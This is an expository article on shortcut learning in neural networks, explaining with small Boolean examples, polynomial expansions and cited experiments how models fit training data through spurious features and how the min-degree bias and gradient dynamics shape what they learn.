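# Shortcut Learning: How a Model Can Fit Its Training Data While Ignoring the Inputs That Matter

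## How a model can fit every training example with the wrong inputs

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model bases its answers on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. The model does well only as long as the two occur together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named the phenomenon and grouped under it problems that earlier work had treated separately, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. One of its examples is an image classifier that recognises cows on pasture but misses a cow on a beach, because it had learned to identify cows by the grass. This can happen even if nothing went wrong in training. A model can get every training example right while ignoring the inputs that matter, as an example with just three bits can show.

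### Sixteen functions that fit four rows

Suppose each input consists of three bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either +1 or −1. The designers want the model to output the product x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two bits agree and −1 when they differ. This product is the intended function, the rule that gives the right answer on all inputs, including those absent from training. It doesn't depend on x₃. But suppose that in every training example, x₃ happens to equal the label, the right answer provided with the input.

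| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Right answer (x₁x₂) | Output of "copy x₃" | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |

A function from three bits to one is a list of eight outputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of them. The training rows fix four of those outputs and leave the other four free, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the training data perfectly. Each of the 16 is an interpolator, and a learning method whose trained model gets every training example right is an interpolating learner. One interpolator is the intended function, x₁x₂, which is right on all four unseen rows. Another is "copy x₃", which ignores both relevant bits and is wrong on all four. Of the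 other 14, four get three unseen rows right, six get two, and four get one.

So copying x₃ is the worst rule that fits every training example, and also the shortest to write down. The irrelevant input x₃ is the only one that predicts the training labels by itself, and x₁ and x₂ are each useless alone. For example, of the two training rows in which x₁ is +1, one has the label +1 and the other −1.

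The number of interpolators grows very fast with the number of bits. Seven bits allow 128 inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 of these inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit the training rows. For comparison, they considered a learner that picks one of these functions at random, and it did no better than chance on the unseen rows. The same is true for three bits, where the 16 interpolators are right on exactly half of the unseen rows on average.

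All of these functions have zero training error, so training error cannot determine which one a network learns. If a trained network does better or worse than chance on unseen inputs, the cause is its architecture, the training procedure, or exceptions that remain in the data.

### What training does, and what a perfect score means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually begins with random weights. At each step, a program runs some of the training examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that is larger the further the outputs are from the labels. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and changes all the weights a little accordingly. This method is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when each step uses a small random batch of examples.

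In the table's four training rows, x₃ equals x₁x₂, so the loss falls by exactly the same amount whether the network's output approaches x₁x₂ or x₃. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the general point that when several functions tie for the lowest training error, an instruction to minimise that error is incomplete, and something else has to determine which function is chosen. In deep learning, gradient descent itself usually selects the function, and it may reach only some of those the network could represent.

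Large networks can easily reach zero training error, even when the labels have no relation to the inputs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, after the experimenters had replaced every label with a random one. With the training settings unchanged, the networks still fitted the whole training set. A perfect training score alone is therefore no evidence that a network has found a relation that holds outside the training data.

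### Why an ordinary held-out test misses the shortcut

The usual safeguard is a held-out test. Designers set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part it has not seen. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of input appear in both about equally often. The test catches ordinary overfitting, such as that of the network that memorised random labels, because memorised answers do not help with new pictures.

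The shortcut of copying x₃ scores 100 per cent on any rows the designers set aside from their data, because those rows are among the first four in the table, where x₃ equals the label.

With only three bits, the held-out rows repeat the training rows. Longer inputs avoid this repetition. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) put the same three bits at the start of a string of d bits and fill the rest at random. (Their label is −x₁x₂, but the change of sign makes no difference here.) With d = 100, as in one of their simulations, a test string will almost never match a training string, but x₃ predicts the label as well on the new strings as on the old.

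Their set-up also allows exceptions. In a fraction λ of the examples, called the minority share, x₃ disagrees with the label. The examples in which it agrees are the majority. The shortcut of copying x₃ is right on all the majority examples and no others, so its accuracy on a held-out test is 1 − λ. In the simulation just mentioned, λ is 0.1, so the shortcut would score 90 per cent.

The same arithmetic holds in any other setting if λ is replaced by the share of disagreeing examples there. Copying x₃ is right half the time if x₃ is unrelated to the answer where people use the model, and never right if x₃ always disagrees with the answer there. Such a change between the training data and the place of use is called distribution shift, and a held-out test from the training distribution cannot detect it. The 90 per cent is a correct measurement of accuracy on the training distribution, and it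 misleads only if someone reads it as a measurement of whether the model computes x₁x₂.

A shortcut therefore does no harm where its feature stays reliable. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyzes this in a model with one stable signal and one shortcut signal. With noise, a strong enough average correlation between shortcut and label in training switches the learned rule to the shortcut. The same trained model can then be harmless on one test set and fail on another, depending on the correlation in the test data. Its error is worse than chance only if that correlation is negative.

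Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either, because a million examples drawn from the first four rows of the table would still include only those four rows. Learning theory can guarantee, under certain conditions, that training accuracy will be close to accuracy on new examples, but Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this guarantee assumes old and new examples come independently from the same distribution.

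A test that breaks up the pairings found in training exposes the shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) runs such a test on robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A, and task B with cue B. The ordinary evaluation keeps those pairs, while a second evaluation crosses them, for example by giving the instruction for A in a scene with cue B. The experimenters count how often the robot attempts the task paired with the cue instead of the one in the instruction, which distinguishes a shortcut from poor execution. The last four rows of the three-bit table are a crossed test of this kind.

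### The horse that could do arithmetic

Psychologists encountered this problem in Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people examined the performance and found no trick. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps reached the right number. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. New sums were in effect a held-out test, but Hans could pass it without doing arithmetic if he could see a questioner who knew the answer.

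Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found that an image classifier with excellent test accuracy recognised many horse pictures by a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The test images came from the same collection and had the same tags, so the accuracy figures did not reveal the problem.

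### Core and spurious features

A core feature is an input, or a function of several inputs, that determines the right answer under the intended function. In the three-bit example, the core feature is the product x₁x₂, and neither bit alone determines the answer. A spurious feature is an input, or a function of inputs, that is associated with the label in training but may not be elsewhere. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature instead of the core feature.

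Researchers have not settled on one formal version of these ideas, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes, and the choice can affect which features count as spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks in training, but carries none in deployment. By that definition, x₃ in the table is not spurious, because x₁x₂ already determines the label and x₃ adds no information.

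The stricter definition fits a different problem, in which the core feature only partly predicts the label. The most accurate predictor on the training distribution then has to use the spurious feature, and a model that ignores it will score lower on the held-out test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which many different predictors do equally well on the held-out test and the training process returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. The three-bit table is a pure case of underspecification, because the intended function would also have scored 100 per cent.

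D'Amour and colleagues also had a practical way to tell the two apart. If a conflict in the data caused all the defects, models trained the same way should all show the same ones. They therefore trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Held-out accuracy stayed about the same, but performance on tests for particular weaknesses varied from one model to the next. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The results don't rule out structural failures in those fields, but they do mean that held-out accuracy left much of the models' behavior undetermined.

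### What breaks the tie

Exceptions in the data have the most direct influence. Adding one row from the lower half of the table to the training set would rule out "copy x₃" and reduce the number of interpolators from 16 to eight. Each further row would halve the number again, and with all eight rows only x₁x₂ would remain.

The shortcuts a model can learn also depend on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, in which every unit reads the whole image, to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to classify them by position. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because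 it applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image. The position rule has the same form as x₁x₂, with left or right as one bit and top or bottom as the other. A shortcut can therefore be a function of several inputs, and a core feature in one task may be spurious in another.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared two architectures on identical artificial data. Transformers, the design behind most language models, handled noisy features better, while plain layered networks made better use of complicated features when given plenty of data. The Transformers had about 35 times as many weights and used different training settings, so architecture may not explain all of the difference.

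The training procedure can change the outcome even when the network and the data stay the same. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that, on Boolean data with a complex core feature and a simpler spurious one, a three-layer network relied heavily on the spurious feature when trained with SGD and drew more on the core feature when trained with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The initial weights also matter. Mingard and colleagues varied the spread of the random initial weights in their seven-bit experiments. A wide spread led to clearly worse results on simple target functions, meaning those whose list of outputs a compression program can shorten a great deal. On very complex targets, networks did poorly whether the spread was wide or narrow. A preference for simple functions helps when the intended function is simple, but in the three-bit table the simplest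 function that fits every training example is the wrong one.

### Never varies, always agrees, almost always agrees

How much room the data leave for a shortcut depends on what is missing from them, and there are three situations to keep apart.

A relevant bit may never vary in training. If the intended function is x₁x₂ and x₂ is +1 in every training example, then x₁x₂ always equals x₁ in training, and "copy x₁" fits perfectly without using x₃. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call the inputs that training never samples the unseen domain, which here is every input with x₂ = −1. Their formula for the interpolators, the functions that fit every training example, is the intended function plus any function multiplied by (1 − x₂). That factor is zero in training, so the added term has no effect there. For instance, adding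 x₁(1 − x₂) to x₁x₂ gives x₁. Which interpolator a network learns depends on its own tendencies, and several architectures learn the min-degree interpolator, the function that fits with the least weight on terms that multiply many bits together.

Alternatively, every relevant bit varies but a spurious feature always agrees with the label, as in the table, so the minority share is zero. All four combinations of x₁ and x₂ occur in training, so the data contain what a learner would need to compute the product, but the product and x₃ are equal in every example.

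The spurious feature x₃ may instead agree with the label in almost all training examples, in which case copying x₃ no longer fits every example. If the inputs had only three bits and all eight combinations appeared in the training data, only the intended function would fit. Real inputs have far more than three bits, though, so a large network can copy x₃ for the majority and use irrelevant details to memorise each exception. It then has zero training error but still depends on x₃ for new examples. Its accuracy on the held-out test will fall by roughly the share of exceptions, and if that share is one per cent, the loss is easy to mistake for ordinary noise.

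## An input bit that never varies in training

When x₂ is always +1 in training, x₁x₂ is indistinguishable on the training data from x₁, and from any mixture of the two whose coefficients add up to 1, such as 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₁x₂. The min-degree interpolator here is x₁. Defining "min-degree interpolator" exactly requires first writing a Boolean function as a polynomial.

### Boolean functions as polynomials

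Any function of d bits, each +1 or −1, is a sum of products of bits, with a number called a coefficient in front of each product. Squares never appear, because x₁² is always 1. Each bit is therefore either in a product or not, which makes 2ᵈ possible products, including the empty one, the constant 1. This way of writing the function is its Fourier-Walsh expansion. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

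½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The coefficient of a product is the average, over all inputs, of the function times that product. The majority vote matches x₁ on six of the eight inputs and differs on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½.

The degree of a function is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any of its terms, so the majority vote has degree 3. Abbe and colleagues use a finer measure, the degree profile, which lists the sum of the squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down. The majority vote's profile is (¼, 0, ¾, 0). The smaller of two profiles is the one with the smaller value at the first entry where they differ. The min-degree interpolator is the function that fits the training data with the smallest profile. There is only one, because if two different functions had the same smallest profile, their average would also fit the data and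 would have a smaller profile.

In the three-bit table, the shortcut "copy x₃" has degree 1 and the profile (0, 0, 1, 0), while the intended function x₁x₂ has degree 2 and the profile (0, 1, 0, 0), so the shortcut is the min-degree interpolator.

If a bit is frozen at +1 in training, the min-degree interpolator is the intended function with that bit replaced by 1. Every product that contains the frozen bit has the same value in training as the product without it, so all its weight can move to the shorter product.

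### Four bits, one of them frozen

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, work through a small case. Their function has four input bits. If x₁ is +1, the right answer is x₂x₃, and if x₁ is −1, it is x₃x₄. The first bit thus selects which pair to multiply. As a formula, this is

f = ½(1 + x₁)x₂x₃ + ½(1 − x₁)x₃x₄,

because one of the two brackets is always 2 and the other 0. Multiplying out gives

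f = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄.

Now freeze x₂ at +1 during training. Writing 1 for x₂ turns x₂x₃ into x₃ and x₁x₂x₃ into x₁x₃, so the min-degree interpolator is

g = ½x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄ = ½(1 + x₁)x₃ + ½(1 − x₁)x₃x₄.

This function still multiplies x₃ and x₄ correctly when x₁ is −1. When x₁ is +1, it outputs x₃ alone and ignores x₂, so it gives the opposite of the right answer whenever x₂ is −1. This happens on a quarter of all inputs. On those inputs, its output differs from the correct one by 2, so the squared error is 4 there and averages 1 over all inputs. The 2022 paper uses half the squared error, which is ½.

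That number is also the Boolean influence of x₂, the probability that flipping x₂ changes the right answer. A flip changes the answer exactly when x₁ is +1, which is half the time. For any function with outputs ±1, half the squared error equals the influence of the frozen bit x_k. Any function can be written as A + x_kB, where A and B do not contain x_k, and the min-degree interpolator is then A + B. The function and the interpolator are equal when x_k is +1 and differ by 2B when it is −1, so half the squared error, averaged over all inputs, is the average of B². When the outputs are ±1, B² is 1 where flipping x_k changes the output and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the influence.

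The later paper by Abbe and colleagues gives the error as four times the influence because it measures error differently, although the learned function is the same. The paper uses the full squared error, which doubles the number, and averages over the unseen domain only, which doubles it again because half of all inputs have the frozen bit at −1. By this convention, the error in the four-bit example is 2.

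Other interpolators have lower error. One is the minimum-norm interpolator, which minimizes the sum of the squared coefficients. It splits each term of g equally between the product with x₂ and the product without it, so ½x₃, for example, becomes ¼x₃ + ¼x₂x₃. Its error is ¼, half that of g. But the improvement comes from hedging. When x₂ is −1, the two halves of each term cancel, so the function outputs 0 on every unseen input and gets none of them right. The min-degree interpolator gets half of them exactly right and the other half exactly wrong.

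Abbe and colleagues trained three architectures on a larger function of the same type, with 11 bits, to see which function networks learn. Three bits point to a window of up to three of the other eight, and the label is the majority vote in that window. They froze each of the eight in turn and repeated every run 40 times. For a plain layered network and a Transformer, the error was close to the influence of the frozen bit. The errors of the third, an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between mixing information across positions and within them, rose and fell with the influence but were offset from it. When x₆ was frozen, the Mixer gave about equal weight to x₆ and the constant 1, which are interchangeable in training, even though the constant has the lower degree.

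### Why longer products cost more

The clearest explanation comes from the random features model, a simple model for which Abbe and colleagues have a theorem. It is a two-layer network in which training adjusts only the output layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the input bits by random weights, adds a random constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function). The model's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the output weights start at zero and gradient descent minimises the squared error, training arrives at the output weights that fit the training data exactly and have the smallest sum of squares. To predict which function the model learns, we therefore need to know which functions require large output weights.

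Suppose the activation function is (1 + z)², where z is the unit's weighted sum of the bits plus its constant. Multiplying out gives terms such as 2w₁x₁ and 2w₁w₂x₁x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are random weights. With d input bits, the theorem's random weights have a typical size of 1/√d, so the coefficient of x₁ in a hidden unit is of order 1/√d and that of x₁x₂ is of order 1/d. In general, the squared coefficient of a product of k bits in each unit is of order 1/dᵏ. For the network's output to contain that product with a coefficient of 1, the squared output weights must add up to something of order dᵏ. With 100 bits, and ignoring constants, that sum is about 100 for a single bit and 10,000 for a product of two bits.

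If x₁ and x₁x₂ are interchangeable in training, the solution with the smallest penalty puts nearly all the weight on x₁. Let α, the leakage, be the share that goes to x₁x₂. The penalty is then roughly α²d² + (1 − α)²d, which is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1), so the leakage goes to zero as the number of input bits d grows. The theorem describes that limit. If the target depends on a fixed number of bits, the learned function converges to the min-degree interpolator as first the number of hidden units and then the number of input bits go to infinity. In the experiments, a random features model leaked a little with 15 input bits and less with 40.

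This model also minimises a norm, but its result differs from that of the minimum-norm interpolator in the four-bit example. That interpolator penalises all polynomial coefficients equally, whereas in this model each extra bit in a product multiplies the penalty by d.

The argument depends on the activation function. If (1 + z)² is replaced with z², the term 2w₁x₁ disappears, and x₁ appears on its own only in 2bw₁x₁, where b is the unit's random constant. Since b is as small as a weight, using x₁ now takes weights as large as using x₁x₂ does, so training no longer favors the lower-degree term.

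ReLU, a very common activation function that outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, is an intermediate case. Under the theory, a product of three bits has no clear advantage over a product of four for ReLU. Abbe and colleagues tested this on the function x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆ with x₁ frozen at +1. The ReLU model replaced x₁x₂x₃ with x₂x₃, as expected, but gave x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆ equal coefficients. A model with the activation (1 + z)⁶ dropped x₁ from both terms.

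### How the bias term absorbs a frozen bit

In a random features model, the hidden layer never changes. Abbe and colleagues also analysed a different simplification, linear networks, in which all layers learn. These networks have no activation function, so they can represent only a constant plus a weighted sum of the bits. Since a frozen bit is always 1 in training, it can be confused only with the constant. Networks represent constants with bias terms, adjustable numbers added to a layer's output.

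In linear regression, a model with a single layer, the bias term and the weight of the frozen bit receive identical updates. If both start near zero, each ends up with half of the constant. The simplest target is x_k itself. With x_k frozen at +1, the model learns ½ + ½x_k, which outputs 0 when x_k is −1. Its error is ¼ under the half-squared convention, although the influence of x_k is 1. The 2022 paper proves that the error of linear regression equals the influence only if the target averages zero over the training inputs.

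In a diagonal linear network with two or more layers and small initial weights, the bias term learns faster than the coefficient of the frozen bit. Each bit's coefficient is a product of several weights, one per layer, while the bias term is a single number. Suppose there are two layers and all the weights start at 0.01. The gradient for each of the frozen bit's weights is initially 0.01 times the gradient for the bias term, because it is multiplied by the other weight. The bias term reaches the required constant before the frozen bit's weights have changed much, and then there is no error left to change them further. Abbe and colleagues prove that with small enough initial weights, the training loss goes to zero and the frozen bit's coefficient stays as close to zero as one likes. The proof assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

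In a fully connected linear network, the weights attached to the frozen bit receive the same updates as the bias terms of the first layer. The bias term of the last layer grows faster than both at first, because its gradient does not pass through any small weights. Abbe and colleagues prove that in a two-layer network this last bias term ends up with nearly the whole constant, provided that the second layer's weights start out larger than the first layer's in a certain sense. For deeper networks this is a conjecture. In an experiment with four layers, the last bias term accounted for more of the constant when the initial weights were smaller.

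The 2022 experiments with linear networks on 11-bit inputs fit this account. With more layers or smaller initial weights, the error moved from the value for linear regression towards the influence. For the target x_k, this is a shift from outputting 0 on unseen inputs towards outputting +1 when the right answer is −1.

### Transformers on 15 bits

The evidence for Transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer on each of three target functions, using every 15-bit string outside the unseen domain. They repeated each experiment ten times and calculated the polynomial coefficients of the function the model had learned.

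| Target | Inputs absent from training | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ |
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄ + … + x₁₅x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | the target, with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁ − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + 1 |

In all three cases, the Transformer learned a function very close to the min-degree interpolator, with coefficients near zero for the replaceable products. The first target is in effect the three-bit table with more terms and 12 irrelevant bits. Training contains only inputs with x₁x₂x₃ = +1, so the product of any two of these bits equals the third, and the Transformer learned to copy single bits instead of multiplying pairs.

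For the second target, both bits vary in training, but one of their four combinations never appears. On that combination, the learned function outputs about −3, although the right answer is +1. A min-degree interpolator's outputs can fall outside the range found in training.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test in *Making Transformers Logical* and measured accuracy. On a product of two bits, their standard Transformer got every seen input right and every unseen input wrong in all five runs. On the majority vote of three bits, it averaged 60 per cent accuracy on unseen inputs, with large differences between runs.

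There is no proof that training a full Transformer leads to the min-degree interpolator. Lintilhac (2026) points out in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* that the evidence that it does consisted of experiments and results for much simpler architectures. Lintilhac also proves that functions with few terms, mostly of low degree, can generalise well in a Transformer. The theorem assumes an idealised learner that finds solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights, so it does not show what ordinary training does when part of the domain is missing.

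A related preference for simple functions can mislead a Transformer even when no combination of inputs is missing from the training data. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured simplicity by sensitivity, the sum of the influences of all the bits. For functions with outputs ±1, this sum is the average degree of the products, weighted by their squared coefficients. In their training data, random errors flipped some input bits but left the labels correct. Transformers did well when the target was a majority vote of an odd number of bits or a product of a few bits. With randomly chosen functions of a few bits, they typically reached nearly the best possible accuracy on new inputs with the same errors but failed on clean inputs, which a held-out test with those errors would have missed. They failed especially when the best rule for the corrupted inputs was less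 sensitive than the target.

### Where the min-degree bias weakens

Abbe and colleagues call the tendency towards the min-degree interpolator the min-degree bias, but in their experiments the bias was only partial. A plain network with four hidden layers put most of the weight on the shorter products but a noticeable amount on the longer ones. So did a very wide two-layer network in the mean-field parametrisation, which scales the output so that the hidden units change substantially during training. Increasing the number of input bits from 15 to 40 did not reduce this leakage onto longer products in either network, so it has a different cause from the leakage in the random features model.

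Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also increased leakage in the plain network on the target x₁x₂. However, the longer product always received less than half the weight, and the network could not be trained at learning rates above 0.2.

Irrelevant bits in the input can also affect whether a model ignores the frozen bit. In one experiment, the target was a product of four bits, one of them frozen. When the input consisted of just those four bits, the Transformer almost recovered the intended function. With a few irrelevant bits added, it again left out the frozen one. The theorem for random features models likewise assumes that the target depends on only a small part of a long input. Since most real inputs contain much that is irrelevant, this exception may have little practical importance.

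The most puzzling results come from causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. Abbe and colleagues trained such a Transformer on products of two bits out of 16, with one of the two frozen, and removed the position embeddings, which tell a Transformer where each input is in the sequence. The min-degree bias persisted for most placements. But when the target was the product of the first two bits, the full product kept 55 per cent of the weight if the first bit was frozen and almost none if the second was. The pattern reversed for the product of the last two bits, with 47 per cent when the last bit was frozen and 6 per cent when the one before it was. Restoring the position embeddings reduced the full product's weight to at most 17 per cent. Abbe and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

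### Training on short inputs

The same problem arises on a larger scale when a model is trained only on short inputs. Let +1 stand for an empty place and −1 for a filled one, and call an input short if it has at most r filled places. Among any r + 1 bits of a short input, at least one is +1, so the product of the r + 1 factors (xᵢ − 1) is always zero. Expanding that product lets us write any product of r + 1 bits in terms of products of fewer bits. By repeating this substitution, Abbe and colleagues prove that for every target, exactly one function of degree r or less agrees with it on all the short inputs.

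For the product of three bits, with at most one −1 in training, this function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. It gives the right answer when at most one bit is −1. When all three are −1, it outputs −5 instead of −1.

The errors grow quickly with length. For a product of k bits, with at most r of them −1 in training, the min-degree interpolator's squared error, averaged over all inputs, is more than the square of the number of ways to choose r things from k − 1. With k = 15 and r = 6, that number is 3,003, and its square is about nine million. Real networks leak and may not make errors this large, but when a plain network was trained on this task, shorter training inputs led to a smaller coefficient for the full product and larger ones for low-degree terms, as predicted.

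The same tendency can speed up learning when long inputs are available. Abbe and colleagues trained a network first on inputs with few −1s and then allowed more in steps, so that it could build the long product from shorter ones. The network learned the product of 30 bits with this curriculum, but failed without it even when given 100,000 examples.

In *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat the general case, in which a block of inputs stays at +1 during training and varies only later. They prove that no learning method can do well on all the functions that fit such data. An ordinary random features model fails whenever the target depends on any bit in that block.

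The paper's main result is that what counts as low degree depends on the building blocks a model uses. Suppose the target is 4x₁ + 3x₂, with x₂ frozen at +1 in training. An ordinary random features model learns 4x₁ + 3. A model whose only input is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ can fit the data by multiplying that input by five, which gives 4x₁ + 3x₂ and is therefore also correct on the unseen inputs. But choosing that combination requires knowing the ratio of the two coefficients in advance.

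Position embeddings are a more practical example of this choice. Chen and colleagues analyse a much simplified model in which attention depends only on position. If each position has its own embedding, training on short inputs leaves the parameters for later positions at zero. With relative embeddings, all pairs of positions at the same distance share a parameter, so training on short inputs also determines what the model does at later positions. The model with relative embeddings extends correctly to longer inputs if and only if every distance the target uses appeared in training.

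### Inputs with more than two values

Much of this theory is specific to bits. In *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024) study inputs that can take other numerical values. They prove that random features models still learn a function of the lowest possible degree if the random weights shrink towards zero while the number of inputs stays fixed. The same is true if the input values are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, where +1 and −1 are the two-valued case.

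With ordinary numbers and the usual random weights, the result can fail even when the right answer is always 1. The min-degree interpolator is then the constant 1. But if x₁ is always 1 in training and the other inputs take at least three values each, a random features model with the activation (1 + z)² learns ⅗ + ⅖x₁ instead.

A Transformer departed further from low degree. Pushkin and colleagues gave it inputs with the values −1, 0 and 1 and the target x₁x₂, and made sure that at least one of x₁ and x₂ was always 1 in training. The min-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. Instead the Transformer settled very close to

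½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4. Putting in the nine possible pairs of values shows that this polynomial is simply the smaller of x₁ and x₂. As a polynomial it is complicated, but in words it is a very short rule. It fits all the training data and is wrong on three of the four unseen pairs. So a Transformer can learn a simple wrong rule without minimising degree, and degree may be the wrong measure of simplicity for inputs like these.

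The result also depends on the training settings. At a learning rate ten times lower, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, though the product x₁x₂ appeared to be keeping a large share of the weight. Pushkin and colleagues also trained for longer than in the earlier Boolean experiments, and suggest that stopping early may strengthen the min-degree bias.

### Steering the model towards the intended function

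Designers who know something about the intended function can use that knowledge to counter the min-degree bias. The third 15-bit target, the sum of products of three neighbouring bits, stays the same when all the bits move one place around the circle. Its min-degree interpolator lacks this symmetry because it treats x₁x₂x₃ differently from the other products. Abbe and colleagues therefore added a regulariser, a penalty in the training loss that grows when shuffling an input's bits changes the network's output. At each step they estimated the penalty from 256 random inputs and one random shuffle.

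The penalty needs no labels, so the random inputs can also come from the unseen domain. With the penalty, the Transformer's error fell from 8.14 to 0.95, and the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ mostly recovered. For comparison, the min-degree interpolator has a mean squared error of exactly 8 over all inputs. The penalty covers every shuffle, but the target is unchanged only by moves around the circle. That mismatch may account for some of the remaining error.

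Ma and colleagues built knowledge of the task into the architecture. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions, which determines how much one draws on the other. They added a mask to these scores that favours the pairs relevant to the task and can change during training. Accuracy on the unseen inputs rose from 0 to 100 per cent for the product of two bits, from 60 to 100 for the majority vote, and from 4 to 99 for a target with cyclic symmetry. Building the same pattern into the initial attention weights was much less reliable, and on the product of two bits it left accuracy at 0 per cent because training erased the pattern. They designed each mask by hand from the known solution, so the result shows that an architecture can override the min-degree bias but doesn't provide a way to discover which inputs matter.

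Often the simplest remedy is to vary the constant input during training. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier work in which including a tiny fraction of long sequences in the training data greatly improved performance on long inputs. A model trained to add only three-digit numbers may learn to ignore any further digits, and a few five-digit examples are enough to make that rule give wrong answers in training.

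## How gradient descent learns the spurious feature first

Suppose x₃ agrees with the label x₁x₂ in 90 per cent of the training examples, so the minority share λ is 0.1. Suppose also that every training step uses new examples, so memorising them doesn't help. The intended function then fits the training data better than copying x₃ does, but gradient descent still finds x₃ first. If the minority share is small enough, the network can still be copying x₃ after seeing as much data as it would have needed to learn x₁x₂ alone. This happens because x₃ produces a much stronger gradient at the start of training, and because most examples produce hardly any gradient once the network uses x₃ confidently.

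### The first gradient

The example here is a two-layer ReLU network with d input bits, and training adjusts both layers. A hidden unit is active on an input if its weighted sum of the bits is positive, and otherwise it outputs 0. The sign of the network's output is its answer. At the start, all the weights are small and random, so the output is close to zero for every input.

While the output is near zero, the gradient for a unit's weight on the bit xⱼ is proportional to the average product of the label and xⱼ over the examples on which the unit is active.

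For x₃, the label times x₃ is +1 in majority examples and −1 in minority examples. The average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The label times x₁ is x₁x₂ · x₁ = x₂, because x₁² is always 1, so the gradient for the weight on x₁ depends on the average of x₂ over the unit's active examples. That average is small because the unit is only slightly more likely to be active when x₂ has the same sign as its weight on x₂. With 100 bits, weights of equal size and a positive weight on x₂, about 54 per cent of the active examples have x₂ = +1 and 46 per cent have x₂ = −1. The average is therefore 0.08, a tenth of the figure for x₃.

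x₁ is useful to a unit only to the extent that the unit already responds to x₂, and vice versa. The weights on x₁ and x₂ therefore have to grow together from almost nothing, whereas the weight on x₃ can grow by itself. In general, each extra bit in a product shrinks the initial gradient by a factor of about √d.

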